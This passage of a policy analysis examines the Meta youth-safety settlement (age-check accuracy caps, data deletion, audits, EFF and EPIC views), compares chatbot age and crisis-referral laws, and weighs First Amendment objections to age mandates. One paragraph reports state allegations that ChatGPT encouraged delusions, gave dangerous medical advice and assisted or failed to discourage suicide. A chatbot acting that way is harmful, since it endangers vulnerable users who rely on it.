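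The caps also exclude minors who deliberately get round the check, so Meta could comply even if far more than 10% of 17-year-olds got through. New York's rules for its SAFE for Kids Act are stricter on this point, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. They require platforms to detect circumvention with 98% accuracy and count inconclusive checks as errors. They also set separate limits of 8% for 16-year-olds and 15% for 17-year-olds, so good results for 16-year-olds can't make up for bad ones for 17-year-olds.

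Under the judgment, Meta must limit repeated attempts at age checks and watch for signs that a supposed adult is a teenager. Users it suspects of being teenagers can take another check or accept the teen version. New users who have not had an age check after 14 days must be treated as teenagers whatever age they gave, though the clause refers to a separate list of protections for those who gave an adult age. EFF expects existing users who decline a check to be treated as teenagers too, unless Meta can establish their age in another way.

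Meta and its suppliers may keep data from age checks only as long as necessary and must then queue it for deletion. The judgment requires deletion within a "reasonable" period but does not specify its length. Meta may keep some technical records for as long as it needs them to detect evasion, and must delete them within 90 days after that. The deletion rules do not cover a user's stated date of birth or the result of the check.

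### Disagreement about the judgment

The states argue that the settlement produces enforceable changes within months. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) emphasises that only a parent can lift the time limits and that an independent auditor can report concerns directly to the states. A court can now enforce a promise that Meta made voluntarily. These terms are a reasonable response to Instagram's record, since many of its earlier protections failed when outsiders tested them.

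In *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026), the American privacy group EPIC accepts that services sometimes need to treat children and adults differently. It approves of the settlement's limits on data, its yearly audits of age checks and its requirement that the checks work across demographic groups. Independent audits of Meta's overall compliance last for five years. EPIC's main criticism is that the settlement leaves Meta free to use behavioural data to keep people on its apps. Teenagers can choose a feed that isn't personalised, but it isn't the default.

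EFF, the digital rights group that employs Greene, objects to the age checks and argues that the judgment increases surveillance. Meta has to look for duplicate accounts using device IDs and phone numbers, examine the friends of children it finds under 13, and study how often teenagers see harmful content. Nothing in the agreement stops the attorneys general from seeking this information for other investigations.

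Some of that data collection is hard to avoid if outsiders are to check whether the protections work. An auditor needs a sample of people whose true ages are known to calculate a missed-minor rate, and must examine what teenagers see to tell whether they see less self-harm content. EPIC values the audits and EFF worries about the data they require, and both have a point. Auditors could reduce the conflict by using small samples of consenting users, but that would not help with the duplicate-account searches, which have to cover many accounts to be useful.

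EFF's objection to the content rules also matters for wrongly restricted adults. Meta has used its restricted goods policy to justify removing information about abortion medication, and its nudity policy has affected posts about breast self-examination. The judgment lets states enforce Meta's promise to keep inappropriate content from teenagers, so Meta may remove borderline posts to avoid a dispute. An adult in a teen account would lose access to the same information.

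The judgment could also lead other companies to adopt the same type of gate. About $5 billion of the money depends on Meta's competitors adopting similar measures, which gives the states a financial reason to press those companies. If competitors agree, Meta's daily limit for teenagers falls to one hour. Matching rules might reduce how many teenagers switch from one social network to another, but they would not cover teenagers who move to a chatbot.

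### What chatbot laws ask for

Chatbot laws differ on whether a company should examine the user or the conversation. California's companion chatbot law, Senate Bill 243, which took effect in January 2026, mainly requires conversation-level protection. For users of any age, a company must have a protocol to prevent its chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and must refer those who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service.

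The California law has extra rules for users the company *knows* are minors, such as a reminder to take a break at least every three hours. As enacted, it does not require the company to find out which users are minors. This spares adults an ID check, but a company that learns less about its users may also have fewer duties towards them.

From July 2027, companies must report each year how many crisis referrals they issued. Like Meta's count of removed accounts, the total will not show how many users the company missed.

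The federal GUARD Act, as Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it in October 2025, would require chatbot companies to verify every user's age, freeze existing accounts until their owners comply, and bar minors from AI companions. A stated date of birth would not be enough. The bill would not help identify adults in crisis, although it would penalise companies whose chatbots encourage suicide.

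Australia's industry codes, which began to cover AI companions in March 2026, fall between the two. They aim to keep children away from sexual conversations and content that promotes suicide, self-harm or disordered eating, and they call for age checks where a chatbot can produce such material. The burden of age checks therefore depends on how dangerous the product is, and a company could in principle reduce its need for them by not offering the material to anyone.

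The states' lawsuits against OpenAI concern both methods. Florida sued in June 2026 and eight more states in October, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). The states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI has pointed to its "age-specific protections" in response. Those may answer part of the complaint about children, but they would not help a delusional adult. A win or settlement that copied the Meta judgment would therefore address only some of the states' allegations.

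### The legal case against age mandates

American opponents of compulsory age checks rely mainly on the First Amendment, which protects the right to receive lawful speech as well as the right to publish it. An adult who has no ID or will not hand it over loses access to material that the government could not ban outright. Anonymity matters too, since people may be unwilling to ask a chatbot about abortion, sexuality or an abusive partner if the question can be traced to them.

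In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornography sites. The Court accepted the burden on adults because states may keep minors from sexual material that is obscene for them. That reasoning is harder to apply to a general chatbot, which people use mostly for homework, recipes and other subjects that minors have a right to discuss. A law that covered only sexual role-play would be easier to defend than one that required an age check before every conversation.

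Courts have been less receptive to some wider mandates. IAPP reports that a court has blocked Utah's law on age checks for social media while a challenge by NetChoice, a technology industry group, continues. The Meta judgment does not settle whether such mandates are lawful, because Meta agreed to its terms instead of asking a court to rule on them. EFF complains that Meta also gave up constitutional defences it could have used to protect its decisions about content.

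A duty to refer suicidal users to a helpline can raise its own free-speech objections, because it requires a company to deliver a message. But the company can comply without learning anyone's name or turning any adult away.
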